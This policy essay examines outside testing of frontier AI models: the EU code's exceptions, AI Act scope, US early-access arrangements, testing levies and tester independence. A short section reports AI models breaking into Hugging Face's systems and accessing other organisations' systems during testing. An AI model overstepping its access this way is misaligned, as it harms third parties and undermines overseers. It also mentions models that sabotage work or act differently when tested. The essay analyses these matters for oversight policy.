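The promise of adequate compute for repeated test runs matters because a single attempt at each task can miss a dangerous ability. But the code doesn't define "adequate". At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's prices, one round of tests costs about $4,400 per model and eight rounds cost about $36,000, and a developer could argue that either budget was adequate.

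A developer can skip the outside test if its new model is as safe as one that has already been through it. The developer has to show that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't add to the risk, and has no other feature likely to make it more dangerous. This exception is sensible because it leaves testers more time for models with new abilities.

The other exception is easier to abuse. A developer can go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any qualified ones. A company that offered unattractive terms might find nobody and then release the model anyway. The company itself would decide whether the risks were acceptable, though it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty.

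Before release, developers must also report to the AI Office what access and resources the outside evaluators had. An official could then see if evaluators got one week, as they did with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and ask why.

Industry lobbyists objected to much of this during the drafting of the code, arguing that compute budgets and broad access went far beyond normal practice. One proposal would have encouraged outside tests before release only when the developer lacked the expertise to assess the risks itself. Frontier developers have plenty of expertise, so the proposal would have exempted the companies whose models most need outside tests.

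### Does the AI Act cover a model before its release?

The EU's first big enforcement case concerns models that caused harm during testing. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies requests for information, after deciding the documents they had volunteered weren't enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests covered "external evaluation" as well as security and monitoring, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

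Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission hadn't announced that it would test either company's models itself.

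Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". The companies can argue that both incidents happened during the kind of internal testing that the Act excludes. Neither company planned a test on real organisations, so it is unclear whether the exception for real-world testing helps the Commission.

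People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Andrš (2026) also argues, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, that a model may fall under the Act even if the company never released it. The code also supports a broad reading, since signatories accept that they should manage risks during development as well as after release. But the code is voluntary and can't extend the law to companies that haven't signed it.

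Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that a similar one in future might not have to be reported. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that Google has since disclosed that a Gemini model accessed three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. The question of whether developers must report such incidents is therefore likely to come up again.

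If the exclusion is broad, the Commission may not be able to demand access until a model is on sale. A developer could then use a powerful model internally for months, including to build the next one, before any regulator had a right to examine it.

### Early access in the United States

The American government gets early access to models by agreement with developers. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The government then asks participating developers to give it those models for up to 30 days before the first release to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

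Thirty days is about 21 working days, so the government could get roughly as much time as the EU's code recommends. But the process covers only cyberattacks, and no outsider checks the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the same official set and apply the standard, which leaves nobody else with the right expertise in a position to catch a mistake.

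The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported. In early November, the White House was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether government testers get reasoning traces or model versions without safeguards, or what happens when a model does badly.

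The government has also used export controls, a much blunter power. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers around the world had no access to them until 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, even though the June order disclaims any licensing requirement.

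The threat of another withdrawal probably makes developers more willing to cooperate with government testers. It doesn't help METR, Apollo Research or university groups, because the government hasn't made their access a condition of release. It may make things worse for foreign testers, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when it lost early access in September. With a published rule, developers would know what they had to do and would have grounds to appeal if officials went too far.

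### How large would a levy have to be?

A small levy could pay for a lot of automatic testing. Running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times on nine models would cost about $320,000:

- $320,000 ÷ 9 models = about $36,000 per model.
- $36,000 ÷ $100 million = about 0.04 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

The $36,000 cost is low partly because the leaderboard leaves so much untested. It covers ordinary work such as coding and customer service, so its scores wouldn't show whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, whether it would sabotage its user's work, whether it behaved better when it recognised a test, or what abilities fine-tuning could bring out. The $36,000 also doesn't pay for experts to read the records and catch errors in the tests.

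A levy that paid for people as well as tokens would have to be larger. The audit prices here are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

| What the levy pays for | Cost | Share of a $100 million training run |
|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard tests, eight times | $36,000 | 0.04% |
| Most basic outside audit | $300,000–$600,000 | 0.3–0.6% |
| Audit with internal documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | 1% or more |

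Even a charge of 1 per cent is small compared with the cost of training, but the final training run is a poor basis for calculating it. That run accounts for only a small part of a developer's research spending, and outsiders often misjudge its size. A developer could also reduce the charge by training the model less and using more compute each time it answers.

A charge on total compute spending would be harder to avoid. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, so a 0.1 per cent charge would raise about $50 million from that company alone, five times the US centre's annual appropriation. Lawmakers could exempt small developers.

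The EU already charges very large online platforms for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, which caps the fee at 0.05 per cent of a company's worldwide yearly net income. The same formula would work badly for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however dangerous its models were. A charge based on revenue or compute would avoid this.

### Who should pay the testers?

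Developers can also offer resources voluntarily, and sometimes on a very large scale. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with these contributions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026):

- The government will provide £100 million.
- OpenAI will provide £100 million in compute and model credits, along with "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models.
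- Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, trusted access and technical support.

Up to two-thirds of the lab's initial resources will therefore come from two developers, and none of that will be cash (EconoTimes, *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs*, 2026). The lab can't use model credits to hire a biologist or switch to a competitor's model. In its announcement, the Cabinet Office gave no end date for the credits and didn't say whether a company could withdraw them.

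This arrangement may be good for the lab's intended work. The lab will be an independent non-profit that uses AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments, and the most capable models are valuable for that. Its announced mission doesn't include testing the donors' models, but its scientists may well notice that a model gives dangerous help with a virus. They would then have to decide how publicly to criticise a company that supplied up to a third of the lab's resources.

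The lab would be a poor template for an evaluator. The EU's code counts an outside evaluator as independent only if it has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A tester that used a few thousand dollars of free tokens would probably still qualify, but one that relied on £100 million of credits from a developer wouldn't, at least for tests of that developer's models. The same British package includes £120 million for the AI Security Institute, and that public money is a better basis for testing the companies.

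A pooled fund could let developers pay for outside testing without choosing the testers. Each company would contribute under a fixed formula, and an independent board would hire the testers and assign them to models. A tester could then publish an embarrassing result without losing a contract with the company. The industry could still lobby for a smaller fund, so the payments would have to be compulsory and hard to change. Developers also shouldn't have a majority on the board, or they would regain control over who tests them.

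The Federation of American Scientists wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, to check the government's assessments of frontier models. The centres' contracts with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money. They also have secure buildings and experience with the agencies that run the tests. But they depend on those agencies instead of developers, and would do much of this work in secret, so although they could catch a technical error by the NSA, they would be badly placed to tell the public if the NSA had ignored a danger.

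A strict ban on developer funding would also exclude many of the people who know most about testing, because companies have paid them to do it. Under the EU's new rules, before the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, but it doesn't have to reject the expert because of them. This seems reasonable while there are so few experienced testers, provided that the Commission publishes the connections it accepts.

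### What independent researchers can get today

Researchers outside the government mostly depend on the developers' own programmes. In 2025, OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offered applicants up to $1,000 in API credits, and Anthropic had a similar programme for safety research. At mid-2026 prices, $1,000 would pay for about one pass of SWE-bench Verified with one model. That is enough for a pilot study or a student's project, but a long agent test with repeated attempts would quickly use it up.

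The companies also choose who gets the credits and can favour projects that suit them. Credits for an ordinary API don't usually include reasoning traces or a version of the model without safeguards. Researchers must also follow the terms of service, which often forbid attempts to get around a model's protections, so anyone who tests those protections without special permission can lose their account.

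The EU's code would improve on this. After a release, signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, to its reasoning where available, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They must publish the criteria for choosing evaluators, and can't train on the test questions without permission. They also can't block evaluators' access or take legal action against them for testing a model or publishing the findings, so long as the evaluators follow rules on matters such as users' private data.

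A company can normally delay publication for no more than 30 business days (six weeks) after it learns of the findings. It can take longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would make an attack more likely. Six weeks is long enough to fix many faults, but the model is already on sale, so customers may use a faulty version in the meantime.

The code's protection applies to evaluators a company has accepted, but it doesn't clearly cover a researcher who was turned down and then found the same fault with an ordinary account. That researcher can't use the Commission's powers either, because Article 92 gives access only to the Commission and the experts it appoints. Under the Digital Services Act, by contrast, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to obtain data from very large online platforms since October 2025, even if the platform doesn't want to share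 it. The EU could create a similar right for AI, with the developer supplying a fixed amount of inference to each approved project. Regulators would have to decide which researchers to trust with a version of the model that has few safeguards, and whether a good proposal from a small university deserves as much computing time as one from an experienced testing company.
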